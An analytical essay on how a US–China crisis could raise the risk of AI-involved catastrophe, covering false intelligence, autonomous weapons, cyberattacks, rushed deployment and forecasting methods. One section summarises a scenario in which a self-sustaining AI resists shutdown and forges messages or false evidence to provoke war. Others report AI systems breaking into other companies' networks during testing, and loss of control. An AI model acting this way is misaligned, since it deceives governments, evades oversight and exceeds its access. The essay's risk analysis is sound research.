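Autonomous weapons from two great powers seldom meet in calm periods, so they have few chances to fight each other. In a crisis, both sides send drones, ships and aircraft into the same stretch of sea, commanders may loosen the rules for opening fire, and jamming can cut the weapons' links to human operators. The risk of a clash must therefore rise steeply from a low level, but whether a clash would lead to a catastrophe is much less certain.

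The loss of an unmanned machine may give leaders an excuse to hold back. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Beardsley and colleagues similarly suggest that states can risk shooting back when neither expects total war. But if an autonomous weapon sinks a crewed ship, the other government has to work out whether anyone ordered the attack, and in a crisis it may assume that someone did. Payne built this problem into the simulated accidents.

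The risk also depends on what is attacked. The Arms Control Association warns in an editorial that autonomous weapons with AI-generated targeting plans could hit sites that support nuclear weapons and provoke a nuclear response. It says India launched such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan. The case shows that states will take this risk, but Pakistan did not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so such attacks do not always lead to nuclear use. Apart from this case, the evidence for this pathway is mostly argument.

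### Cyberattacks on infrastructure

AI helps attackers find weaknesses in power grids, ports and communications. A government that has broken into a rival's network in peacetime usually gains more by staying hidden than by causing damage. A crisis can make attacking the better option, because the access may be of little use once fighting starts and the rival changes its defences.

Schuler reports a wartime example. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, said in September 2026 that it had disrupted an Iran-linked actor who was using the model to compile targeting material on American naval forces. The actor had built a tool for tracking naval positions from public data and had directed Claude to research weaknesses in ships' satellite terminals and in industrial control systems. Because this account comes from a named company, it is firmer evidence than an anonymous one. It shows that an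 adversary used AI to prepare for attacks, but not that an attack followed.

A cyberattack alone is unlikely to kill as many people as a war, though a long winter blackout could come close. The larger danger may be that the victim misreads an intrusion. Spying on a military network can look the same as preparing to disable it, and in a crisis the victim has to guess which is happening. If the network carries warnings of a missile attack, a government that fears losing it may feel pressure to act early. An intrusion that would have led to a diplomatic protest in a calm year could then be mistaken for the start of a war. A crisis therefore raises the risk even if it doesn't increase the number of intrusions.

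### Hurried deployment of poorly tested systems

Armed forces preparing for war have reason to field new systems before they finish testing them. The United States was already moving quickly without the pressure of a confrontation with China. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy for an "AI-first" force, covering everything from campaign planning to strikes. By February, the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). CNN found that military and intelligence organisations used different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for checking AI-generated information.

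The US military then used these systems at scale in the war with Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that a note identifying one target as a school was missed. The senators' letter cites reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographic data in a strike on Minab, in Iran, which may be the same case. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, said that a command that failed to verify its intelligence had no excuse, and that the profession of targeting had withered over two decades. That decline suggests that part of the problem is a shortage of people able to check the software's output.

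Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, gives a reason to expect a smaller effect. It argues that AI's military consequences depend on how organisations use it, and that armed forces absorb new technology slowly. If so, a six-week crisis can't transform how an army fights, though it can lead officers to skip checks on the tools they already have. A confrontation that lasts a year or more could have a much larger effect.

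Hurried deployment also has longer-lasting effects than the other pathways, because a system that an army rushes into service usually stays there after the crisis ends. If such a system added 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of catastrophe and stayed in use for ten years, the total addition would be about one percentage point, as much as the illustrative one-month crisis added directly. This is one of the few ways a short crisis could justify raising a ten-year forecast.

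### Provocation by a third party or by an AI system

Strategists have long worried about *catalytic nuclear war*, in which a third party, usually imagined as a smaller state or a terrorist group, deliberately sets two nuclear-armed states against each other or worsens an existing crisis between them. Ankit Panda, a specialist in nuclear policy, argues in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (2026) that the third party could now be an AI system. The paper considers systems that earn enough money to pay for their own computing power and keep running without human involvement. Such a system would be hard to shut down because it would not be confined to one company's data centre.

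It would not need access to any nuclear weapon. Panda suggests that it could

- pay a militia to start violence on a disputed border between nuclear-armed neighbours,
- forge messages from one government to another, or
- pose for years as a reliable amateur analyst of missile bases, then publish false evidence during a crisis that one side had moved its warheads forward.

A system might do such things even if war were not its goal. For example, if two nuclear powers began regulating the computing infrastructure it depended on, a crisis between them might delay the regulation. Even if investigators discovered the system, a frightened government might conclude that an adversary was controlling it.

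The false analyst's deception matters mainly because a crisis is under way. In a quiet month, spy agencies would have time to check an alarming claim, but on the third day of a confrontation a false report could shorten a government's estimate of its warning time and lead it to raise its alert level. So if such systems existed, a crisis would multiply the danger from them by a large factor. Panda treats them as plausible in the near term but not yet real, and the evidence for this pathway is a chain of possible steps. The example also assumes that the deceived government lacks equally capable AI that could detect the fraud.

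An AI system trying to keep itself running would also have strong reasons to avoid nuclear war, which would destroy data centres, power stations and paying customers. It would help cause one only if it misjudged how far a crisis could escalate, as human leaders sometimes do.

Some of the capabilities have appeared in tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their systems unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal testing (Biddle 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*). Those systems were not supporting themselves or trying to influence governments, so the incidents are better evidence of what an AI system could do than of whether one would provoke a war.

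Human third parties already supply information that could affect a crisis. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that MizarVision, a Chinese company, says it identified American weapons in the Middle East before the fighting with Iran and revealed the refuelling patterns of carrier groups. The company does not disclose its sources, and its claims also advertise its services. If the claims are accurate, a private firm can help one side in a war without orders from its government, and the other side may not believe that the firm acted alone.

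### Forces that push the other way

Leaders who can see a catastrophe coming often take more care, which may be why Colaresi and Thompson found no clearly higher hazard of war between major powers. Leaders might also take more care with AI. A president who would let software sort routine intelligence in a calm month might insist that people check every item before a confrontation with China.

The ship incident partly supports this idea. The planned boarding seems to have been serious enough for officials to recheck the original intelligence, and they found the error in time, but only after aircraft had taken off. A review that begins when forces are ready to act is less useful against a false missile warning, which leaves leaders minutes to respond. Extra review therefore probably offsets much of the added risk in slow-moving incidents at sea, but much less of it in a nuclear alert.

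Mistakes can also lead to better rules. The senators asked investigators to look for other serious failures in AI-assisted targeting that the public had not heard about. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would require new reporting on the Pentagon's use of commercial AI models, though its guidance for large AI contractors would be voluntary. Perry World House argues that slow adoption gives governments time, because an agreement reached now would still cover military systems that are years from routine use. The Arms Control Association's editorial proposes that nuclear powers discuss automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. These measures would help in a crisis only if they were already in place.

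The strongest argument that AI could lower the hazard is that it could improve warning of attacks. A system that compares thousands of sensor readings might recognise faster than a tired officer that an apparent missile is a moonrise or a research rocket, and might show a frightened government that its rival's reserves had stayed in their barracks. This benefit would be largest in a crisis, when false alarms are most dangerous, so it could offset much of the added risk. It is also harder to observe than the added risk, because journalists report near-clashes such as a ship that was almost boarded, but hardly anyone reports false alarms that a computer quickly dismissed.

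### Catastrophes that may not depend on a crisis

Other routes to an AI-involved catastrophe depend little on relations between states. A lone attacker could use AI to develop a biological weapon whether or not the United States and China are at odds. An AI system could also escape its developers' control during ordinary testing, and the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems happened during such tests.

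A crisis might still affect these risks indirectly. Security agencies might move staff from criminal cases to the confrontation, and governments might stop sharing information about dangerous groups. Tighter border checks and closer surveillance would reduce the risks. Rival laboratories might also cut safety testing short if governments began to treat AI development as part of the contest. These effects are speculative, and there is no good reason to assume a large increase in risk.

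How much a crisis should change the overall risk estimate therefore depends on which routes to catastrophe a forecaster considers most likely. One Anthropic employee quoted by The Straits Times put the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10% within a decade, or a little over 1% a year. Biddle argues that public alarm about rogue AI has drawn attention away from the military's use of ordinary chatbots, which could lead to nuclear war even with people nominally in charge.

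Suppose one forecaster thinks that 90% of the risk is independent of interstate crises and another thinks that only 10% is. If a crisis raises the rest of the risk to 14.5 times its average, as it did for the illustrative pair of states, the first forecaster should raise the total hazard about 2.4-fold while the crisis lasts, and the second about 13-fold. Even if they agreed about everything happening in the Taiwan Strait, their multipliers would differ by a factor of more than five.

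## Can a crisis hazard be estimated for AI-involved catastrophes?

Forecasters can't compare the rates of AI-involved catastrophes in crises and in calm periods, because none have occurred. They can still split the risk into steps, as nuclear forecasters do, and look for evidence on each step.

### The nearest attempt

Kempkey and colleagues come closest to a model of this kind. They ask whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of great-power war make catastrophes more likely as AI improves. For the route that runs through great-power war, they offer two models, each a product of several factors. Model A follows a single smaller war:

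P = R_war × R_inv × R_esc × (1 − R_de)

R_war is how often smaller wars begin, and R_inv is the chance that great powers join one on opposing sides. R_esc is the chance that their involvement escalates toward a direct clash, and R_de is the chance that diplomacy or restraint stops it. With invented figures of one smaller war a year, 20%, 10% and 95%, the product R_war × R_inv × R_esc × (1 − R_de) is 0.1% a year. Once a smaller war has begun, a forecaster should drop R_war. The paper labels the whole product a probability *given* a smaller war, which is correct only without R_war.

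Model B covers the combined effect of all smaller wars on relations between great powers:

P = E_inst × R_crisis × R_c→g

R_crisis is the rate of great-power crises, and R_c→g is the chance that one of them becomes a war. E_inst is a multiplier for how much smaller wars add to the risk by eroding trust, changing alliances and giving armies a place to test AI weapons. A value of 1 means no effect. If great powers have a crisis every four years and 4% of those crises become wars, the risk of a great-power war is 1% a year, and an E_inst of 1.5 would raise it to 1.5%.

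The two models' results shouldn't be added, because a proxy war with Washington and Moscow on opposing sides is likely to produce a great-power crisis, and Model B would then count some of Model A's wars again. Kempkey and colleagues point out a related problem, which is that the spread of AI capabilities drives several of their pathways. Treating the pathways as independent overstates the total where they share a cause and understates it where they reinforce each other. The researchers don't estimate which effect is larger.

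They also decline to estimate the size of any change. When they call a rise in a factor "likely", they mean that it will probably happen, and they warn readers not to infer a large one, so a forecaster can't treat "likely" as a doubling. Their evidence shows why sizes are hard to estimate. States honoured 23% to 30% of their alliance obligations when every treaty is counted, but about 75% when only specific military commitments are counted. The choice of reference class alone could change R_inv threefold.

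They give no formula for loss of control over AI systems because they think even rough parameters would be falsely precise. They describe three ways war could raise the risk: armies might rush to deploy poorly aligned systems, give them more access and autonomy, and find their failures harder to notice or stop. Leaving out a formula is reasonable in a paper that sets research priorities, but it doesn't help someone who has to estimate the total risk, because adding up only the other pathways treats the risk from loss of control as zero.

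Kempkey and colleagues' discussion of the Cold War is the most useful part of their work for crisis forecasting. Dozens of proxy wars led to no direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They take this as a sign that the two countries successfully managed a constant danger, and they worry that AI will weaken the conditions that made this possible: hours to decide, established channels of communication, and enough distance between patrons and proxies to allow restraint.

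The record can't show whether the danger was constant. A 0.5% risk per proxy war could come from a 50% chance of escalation with crisis management that succeeds 99% of the time, or from a 1% chance of escalation with management that succeeds 50% of the time. If AI lowered that success rate by nine percentage points, the risk would rise tenfold in the first case and by less than a fifth in the second.

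Kempkey and colleagues support the first reading with evidence from outside proxy wars. Between 1977 and the mid-1980s, American officers held more than 20,000 first-stage conferences about possible missile attacks, and 1,152 went on to a second stage. In a separate study of 58 cases where a great power had committed to defend an ally, the commitment failed to stop the adversary 41.4% of the time. This evidence makes very low danger implausible, but it doesn't measure how often a proxy war pushed two great powers toward fighting each other. The zero also depends on leaving out Korea, where American and Chinese troops did fight.

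### A hazard for each pathway

A more general model gives every route to catastrophe its own hazard and adds them up:

λ = b₁A₁C₁ + b₂A₂C₂ + b₃A₃C₃ + …

Here b is a pathway's hazard in calm periods at some starting date. The averaging formula requires this calm hazard, not the annual average. The *capability factor* A is how much changes in AI have multiplied b since that date, and the *crisis factor* C is the ratio of crisis hazard to calm hazard, set to 1 in calm periods. Either factor can be below 1, for instance if better AI makes fewer mistakes or if leaders check its work more carefully in a crisis. All figures in this table are invented.

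| Pathway | Calm hazard at the start, per year | Capability factor | Crisis factor | Hazard now, in calm | Hazard now, in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False intelligence leads to war | 0.02% | 2 | 20 | 0.04% | 0.80% |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | 0.05% | 3 | 5 | 0.15% | 0.75% |
| Loss of control during testing | 0.10% | 3 | 1 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| Total | | | | 0.49% | 1.85% |

The crisis multiplies the total hazard by 3.8, although no single pathway has that multiplier. If the capability factor for loss of control rose from 3 to 10, the total annual hazard would be 1.19% in calm and 2.55% in crisis. The ratio would fall to 2.1, but the crisis would still add 1.36 percentage points a year. Any single multiplier for "AI risk in a crisis" will therefore become outdated when the mix of risks changes.

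The formula assumes that a crisis has the same proportional effect however capable AI is. That may be wrong, because officers might rely on a good system during a crisis far more than on a poor one. A forecaster who believes this can add a further factor that applies only when capability and tension are both high, but there is little evidence about how large it should be.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes two methods from the nuclear power industry for laying out the steps within each pathway. A *fault tree* works backward from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An *event tree* works forward from an initial fault, branching each time a safety system or an operator succeeds or fails. Assigning probabilities to the branches is harder, and there are few methods for doing so in catastrophic AI scenarios.

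Most proposals rely on expert judgment. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) ties each model parameter to an indicator of AI capability, and experts estimate the parameter's value at each level of the indicator. They investigate and estimate alone, discuss their reasons, and estimate again before their answers are combined. This is a practical way to get a capability factor, because researchers can look up the estimates again when a new model scores higher on the indicator. They could also get a crisis factor by asking the same experts for each value in a calm month and in a crisis.

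Expert estimates are starting points that should be revised in light of evidence. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian updating for this, and warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure. Experts asked in the week after CNN reported the near-boarding of a Chinese ship would probably give higher estimates than they would have a month earlier.

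Tension short of war is especially hard to include in such an estimate. In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, poppinfresh (2022) assigns a probability to each step from great-power war to existential catastrophe and estimates a 1% to 2% chance of such a catastrophe before 2100. According to the post, tension alone could raise the risk by making cooperation harder and speeding up military AI, but could also lower it, for example by speeding up work on defences. poppinfresh left this pathway out of the model because its net effect was too uncertain, and expects some of the remaining estimates to change tenfold with more research.

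### Counting each war once

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a forecaster estimates a 1% annual chance of a catastrophic great-power war and a 0.5% annual chance of an AI-involved catastrophe. Adding them gives 1.5%, which is too high if some of the wars also involve AI, because those wars are counted twice. Sorting each catastrophe into exactly one cell of a table avoids the double counting.

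| | AI is a link | AI is not a link | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power war | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| No great-power war | 0.2% | not forecast | 0.2% |
| Total | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

The combined risk is 1.2%. The 0.3% belongs to both "war" and "AI", and a forecaster can report it under either heading as long as the forecaster counts it only once in the total.

A historical base rate of war can also lead to double counting, because it already includes wars that began with human intelligence errors. Suppose these errors account for 0.1 percentage points of the 1% annual base rate, and AI doubles the rate of errors. The risk from false intelligence rises to 0.2 points, but the base rate already includes half of that, so the annual chance of war rises only to 1.1%.

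Estimates from present-day forecasters have the opposite problem, because a forecaster who gives a 1% chance of war this year may already be accounting for AI. Before adding anything for AI, it helps to ask forecasters what their estimate would be if armed forces used no AI.

### False intelligence, worked through

The best-documented pathway is a false report, written with AI, that leads one great power to use force against another. This pathway has four inputs, all guesses chosen to show how the arithmetic behaves. The middle value in each row is the geometric mean of the low and high values.

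| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously false AI-written reports per crisis that seem to call for force | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |
| Share that nobody catches in time | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that commanders use force because of an uncaught report | 5% | 15% | 45% |
| Chance that war follows | 0.5% | 2% | 8% |
| Expected wars per crisis | 0.000001 | 0.0006 | 0.36 |

The middle inputs give a 0.06% chance of war per crisis, about a twentieth of the 1.2% that the illustrative pair of states faced in a one-month crisis. The low inputs give a one-in-a-million chance, and the high inputs give 0.36 expected wars, or a 30% chance of at least one. The expected number of wars differs by a factor of 360,000 between the low and high inputs, although no single input varies by more than a factor of 100.

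Other evidence can narrow this range a little. Between 8% and 21% of past crises outside long wars reached full-scale war by any route, so a 30% chance from false reports alone is hard to believe. On the share of false reports that nobody catches, Defense One (2026) reports that Wharton researchers found people using language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on them even when they knew the answer was wrong. That argues against the low figure of 2%. In the one known case, officials caught the error before anyone boarded the ship, which suggests a lower share. But an uncaught error might still look like a justified operation, so the known cases are more likely to be ones that somebody caught.

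The extremes also exaggerate the uncertainty, because they require every guess to be wrong in the same direction. A *Monte Carlo simulation* draws a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. If each low and high value marks a 90% range, with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the errors are independent, the 90% range for the result is about 0.002% to 1.7% per crisis, which is still a span of more than 700-fold.

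The average of those simulated results is about 0.4%, roughly seven times the middle estimate, because a few very high values pull it up. The average is the right figure to use for a single probability. If a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, their overall probability of war is 1%. Uncertainty about a small risk is therefore a reason to give a higher probability than the middle inputs suggest.

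Multiplying average inputs can also mislead if they rise and fall together. Suppose half of crises are slow, with one false report and a 2% chance that it goes uncaught, and the other half are hectic, with three false reports and an 18% chance that each goes uncaught. The averages are 2 and 10%, as in the middle column, and their product is 0.2 uncaught reports per crisis. The true average is 0.28, because more reports arrive when people have less time to check them. Other steps may move in opposite directions. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that great powers deeply involved in proxy wars work harder to keep their role deniable, which makes escalation less likely.

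The first input accounts for the largest share of the variation in the simulation, nearly half on a logarithmic scale. If armed forces counted their false AI-written reports and shared the number, the 90% range would shrink from more than 700-fold to about 120-fold.

The crisis factor, the risk in a crisis month divided by the risk in a calm month, may be easier to estimate than the risk itself, because anything that is the same in both cancels. If a crisis month produced ten times as many false reports, and doubled both the share that go uncaught and the chance that an uncaught report leads to the use of force, the crisis factor would be 40, as long as force is equally likely to lead to war in both. If force is more likely to lead to war in a crisis, the factor would be higher. But the forecaster still has to multiply this factor by the rate of catastrophe in calm months, which is almost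 unknown.

### What zero catastrophes can rule out

No AI-involved catastrophe has yet happened in a great-power crisis, which puts an upper bound on the risk, just as 20 crises without nuclear war ruled out a risk much above 14% in each. If p is the risk per crisis and n is the number of crises, setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers call this the *rule of three* and use it when a drug trial finds no serious side effects.

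After ten crises without an AI-involved catastrophe, the rule of three puts a ceiling of 30% on the risk per crisis, at 95% confidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises using the rule only for samples above 30, and the exact ceiling for ten crises is 26%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends an exact formula for small trials, partly because it allows other confidence levels. At 80% confidence, the ceiling is 15%. All these figures are upper limits, so reading "up to 30%" as "about 30%" would mistake a lack of evidence for evidence of high risk.

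Ten may also be too high a count. The International Crisis Behavior data end in 2021, before armed forces had today's language models, so most of the crises on record provide no evidence about those models.

The rule becomes more useful when a forecaster applies it to an earlier, more frequent step. Suppose investigators found 100 seriously false AI-written reports from past crises, and none had led anyone to use force. The ceiling on the chance that such a report leads to force would be 3%. With two such reports per crisis and a 2% chance that war follows force, the ceiling on war through this pathway would be about 0.12% per crisis, far below 30%. Much of that improvement depends on the 2%, which is a guess, but forecasters can base it on how often armed incidents became wars in crises that had nothing to do with AI.

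Finding no cases of something is good evidence that it is rare only if the search was thorough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells doctors to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before trusting a trial that found none. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city survey in which nobody reports a burglary. If 99% of residents answered, burglary is probably rare, but if 10% answered, the survey reveals little about how common it is. Nobody could overlook a catastrophic war, so missed cases don't undermine the 30% ceiling. The search for false reports and other near misses is much less thorough.

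### Capability and tension rose together

Estimating the crisis factor requires separating the effect of tension from the effect of better and more widely used AI. In 2026 both increased at once. In January the Pentagon announced its strategy to speed up the use of AI, and in late February the United States went to war with Iran. In that war, the American military reportedly used AI for target selection at scale for the first time, according to The Decoder. The campaign totaled 13,000 strikes in 38 days, according to War on the Rocks. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reports that on May 1 the Pentagon said eight companies had agreed to deploy their most advanced AI on its classified networks.

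Suppose a researcher found two serious AI-related military errors in a calm year with older systems and 24 in a tense year with newer ones. The twelvefold rise could come entirely from greater capability, entirely from the crisis, or from both, with capability tripling the errors and the crisis quadrupling them. All three explanations fit the data, but they predict 24, two and six errors, respectively, in the next calm year with the newer systems.

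A calm year with new systems would therefore be very informative, as would comparisons within 2026 between commands that used the same software, some close to the fighting and some far from it. Researchers should count errors per 10,000 AI-assisted reports, because busier offices make more errors. Older crises, such as the Yinhe case, provide evidence on high tension without AI.

Simulations can also change the crisis and hold the AI system fixed. Payne's war games came close to this, because the same models played with and without deadlines. The result highlighted in Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026), that chatbots almost always threatened to use nuclear weapons, is much less useful for estimating a crisis factor, because every game was a crisis and there is no calm condition for comparison. Such simulations also measure how the software behaves, whereas most of the danger in the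 worked chain comes from how people respond to it.

Even good comparisons leave open whether to hold the level of AI use fixed, because rivalry is one reason armed forces adopt AI. Euronews reports that one of the main arguments for building autonomous weapons is the fear that a rival will build them first. If a confrontation with China led the Pentagon to double its use of AI, a comparison that held AI use fixed would leave out part of the confrontation's effect. This hardly matters for a one-month forecast, because few armies can retool in a month, but a five-year forecast should include the extra adoption.

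### Near misses that surface late or never

Counts of precursor events depend on someone making them public. The incident with the Chinese ship took place in the spring and became public in September. The Soviet submarine incident of 1962 did not become widely known for about forty years. Secret records can also be far longer than public ones. Baum and colleagues listed 60 incidents from the whole nuclear age that might have led to nuclear war, while the American early-warning system alone recorded 1,152 second-stage alerts in less than a decade, though most of those were surely less serious.

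Public registers of AI incidents now exist. The AI Incident Database (2026) added 148 numbered incidents between May and July 2026, including fake images, impersonation and AI-assisted layoffs. The ship incident could not be among them because nobody had reported it yet. The OECD's monitor also records events that caused no harm. OECD's *Deployment of AI-Powered Autonomous Vessels to Track Chinese Ghost Fleets* (2026) classifies the launch of uncrewed ships off San Diego as an "AI hazard" because the ships might contribute to escalation. Such launches are very loose precursors, and counting them alongside the near-boarding would measure news coverage more than danger.

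Incidents can also be misdated. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) places the incident during the war with Iran, while The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* places it when President Trump was awaiting a September visit from China's leader, Xi Jinping. A researcher who relied on the Jerusalem Post account would pair the incident with a period of summit diplomacy instead of a war in the Middle East, and would underestimate the crisis factor.

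Late reports are easier to correct for than incidents that are missed altogether. If researchers learn from older cases that only 40% of near misses become public within six months, they can multiply the latest six months' count by 2.5. To estimate how many incidents are missed altogether, they can compare two registers. Suppose one has 50 incidents, another has 40, and 20 appear on both. The second register includes 40% of the first one's incidents, so if it includes the same share of all incidents, the true total is about 100. This works only if the registers are independent. The AI registers both draw on the news, so they will tend to miss the same events, and the method will underestimate the total.

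Neither correction accounts for incidents that governments keep secret, and some governments keep nearly all of them secret. Experts quoted by Euronews in March 2026 said there was no public information suggesting that China had integrated AI into its military. That could reflect Chinese caution, but reporters would also be much less likely to learn of a Chinese equivalent of the ship incident. Public data can therefore support a lower limit on the number of near misses, mostly American ones, but not the rule of three, which requires knowing how many incidents there were.

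### A rate that will not hold still

AI changes so quickly that old evidence may describe systems nobody uses any more. Suppose there has been one crisis a year for ten years, none with a catastrophe, and the risk has doubled from each crisis to the next. The early crises were then so safe that surviving them is little evidence about the current risk. The 95% upper bound on the risk in the most recent crisis is about 86%, compared with 26% if the risk had stayed constant, so a forecaster would learn almost nothing about the next crisis from the previous ten.

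The risk could also fall if newer models make fewer errors per task, but it depends on how many tasks people hand over too. A model that makes half as many mistakes per task but does ten times as many tasks makes five times as many mistakes overall. Forecasters should estimate the two factors separately, because benchmarks can track error rates and procurement records can track the number of tasks. That number may change more slowly than the technology does. War on the Rocks argues that without more investment in training and infrastructure, adoption in the Pentagon will stay confined to a handful of offices.

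Expressing risk per use instead of per year helps for the same reason. Forecasters can check an error rate of one in 10,000 reports against recent work and revise it when a new model arrives. The crisis factor may stay accurate longer, because it depends partly on features of governments that change slowly, such as how few people take part in urgent decisions, but this is untested until someone estimates the factor for two generations of AI. Until then, a forecaster should give every capability factor an expiry date, perhaps the release of the next major model, and widen the range after that date.

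### Ord's measure of a risk factor

The philosopher Toby Ord offers a way to measure the influence of great-power conflict without listing every pathway. He describes it in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. An *existential risk* is a threat that could itself destroy humanity or its long-term potential, such as an engineered pandemic. A *risk factor* raises the chance of such a catastrophe, often by making other threats worse. To measure one, imagine pressing a button that removes it, and ask how far the total risk falls:

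size of the factor = total risk − total risk without the factor

Ord puts total existential risk over the next century at about one in six. He guesses that removing the possibility of great-power war would cut it by about a tenth, or roughly 1.7 percentage points, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. That reduction is far larger than his estimate of the risk from asteroids, although an asteroid could kill everyone directly and most great-power wars could not.

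The measure avoids double counting for a single factor. It compares total risk before and after pressing the button that removes the factor, so it subtracts a war involving AI only once. The sizes of separate factors still can't be added, because the factors overlap. If climate change makes great-power war more likely, the buttons for climate change and great-power war each remove some of the same risk.

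Ord's guess also connects to the averaging formula. It is a population attributable risk, the measure cancer researchers use for the share of risk that would disappear if a factor were removed. If the factor worked only through crises, and crises took up 5% of the time, his guess of a tenth would imply a total hazard about 3.2 times as high in crisis as in calm. If crises took up 20% of the time, the ratio would be 1.6. Ord's button also removes the arms races and mistrust of calm years, so the ratio for crises themselves could well be smaller. His guess is hard to reconcile with a crisis that multiplies *total* existential risk by 20, unless crises take up only about 0.6% of the time, or two days a year.

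This is a consistency check rather than independent evidence, because Ord's figure of one-tenth is also a guess. His figure also concerns existential catastrophes, and a crisis could have a much larger effect on the risk of disasters that kill a million people but leave humanity's future intact.

Ord doubts arguments that need two disasters to strike together, since two independent one-in-100 events coincide only once in 10,000 times. A great-power crisis and a serious AI failure are a more plausible pair than most, because the crisis can make the failure more likely. That increase matters only if the underlying risk is large. Raising a 10% risk by a tenth brings it to 11%, while multiplying a one-in-a-million risk by 20 brings it to only 0.002%. Ord puts the risk from AI itself at about 10% over the century, so even a modest crisis factor for loss of control could matter more than a very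 large one for false intelligence.

Unlike Ord's measure, which counts only the risk a factor causes, a hazard ratio can also reflect traits that existed before the crisis. In a later update to his estimates, Ord similarly distinguishes actions that change a risk from evidence that reveals what it was all along. If AI-related errors are more common in crises only because the commands that handle crises were already careless, eliminating crises would prevent none of those errors.

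## How could crisis-conditional AI forecasts be tested?

Forecasters who estimate how much a crisis raises the risk of an AI-involved catastrophe can test their estimates without waiting for a catastrophe. They can check whether their answers are consistent with each other on the day they give them, and compare them with smaller events within months.

### Asking the same question twice

In a *paired conditional question*, forecasters estimate the chance of an event if a condition is met and the chance if it isn't. Forecasters already answer such questions about wars. During the 2026 war with Iran, Sentinel, a team that tracks global risks, gave a 39% chance that the United States would put more than 1,000 troops on the ground in Iran before July. The team expected American hostilities to end around August 12 if that happened and around May 30 if it didn't.

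Researchers could ask forecasters for the probability of an AI-involved catastrophe in 2027 with and without a US–China crisis. A referee must be able to recognise the crisis from public facts, which rules out the International Crisis Behavior definition because it rests on leaders' perceptions. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) defines the condition more simply in several of its questions, as more than 500 deaths in fighting between two named adversaries in one calendar year. This condition is easy to apply, but it is met only after the crisis has turned violent. An earlier trigger would be one side's forces firing on, ramming or seizing the other's ship or aircraft.

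An AI error can also start a crisis. If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship in spring 2026 because of such an error and a confrontation had followed, a question about the whole year would have counted an AI incident in a crisis year, even though the incident came before the crisis. Asking about the 90 days after a crisis begins, and about an ordinary 90 days for comparison, avoids this problem and sets the time limit that participants in the Carnegie workshops lacked.

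### The weighted-average check

The two answers, weighted by the chance of a crisis, must reproduce the overall forecast:

P(catastrophe) = P(crisis) × P(catastrophe if crisis) + P(no crisis) × P(catastrophe if no crisis)

This is the averaging formula again, with probabilities over a fixed period in place of hazards. Suppose a forecaster gives these answers for the next year:

- a 0.5% chance of an AI-involved catastrophe,
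- a 20% chance of a US–China crisis,
- a 2% chance of catastrophe if there is a crisis, and
- a 0.4% chance if there isn't.

Each answer looks reasonable alone, but they are inconsistent, because 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.4% is 0.72%, not 0.5%. Changing any one of them would be enough to fix this.

| Answer changed | From | To | Risk in crisis divided by risk without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall chance of catastrophe | 0.5% | 0.72% | 5 |
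| Chance if there is a crisis | 2% | 0.9% | 2.25 |
| Chance if there is no crisis | 0.4% | 0.125% | 16 |
| Chance of a crisis | 20% | 6.25% | 5 |

Arithmetic can't show which answer was wrong, so the forecaster has to revisit the reasons for each number. The crisis multiplier ends up anywhere from 2.25 to 16, depending on which answer the forecaster changes.

Some sets of answers can't be repaired this way. If the forecaster had said 0.5% overall, 2% in a crisis and 0.6% otherwise, no probability of a crisis would make the answers consistent, because the overall forecast is a weighted average of the other two and can't be lower than both. Williams and colleagues discarded answers like these, along with answers that contradicted the respondent's written reasoning. They dropped fewer than 5% of the forecasts, but 50 of their 151 respondents had at least one dropped. The respondents were nuclear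 experts and superforecasters, and the median respondent spent nine hours on the project.

Williams and colleagues asked how various events before 2030 would change the chance that nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045. They reported each change relative to the respondent's overall forecast, which already accounts for the possibility of the event. In the last column, the same formula converts the median expert's answers into a comparison with a world where the event doesn't happen.

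| Event before 2030 | Chance of event | Risk relative to overall forecast | Risk relative to no such event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 500 deaths in Russia–US fighting | 5% | 3.1 times | 3.5 times |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 times | 4.1 times |
| Over 500 deaths in China–US fighting | 10% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| Over 500 deaths in India–Pakistan fighting | 20% | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |

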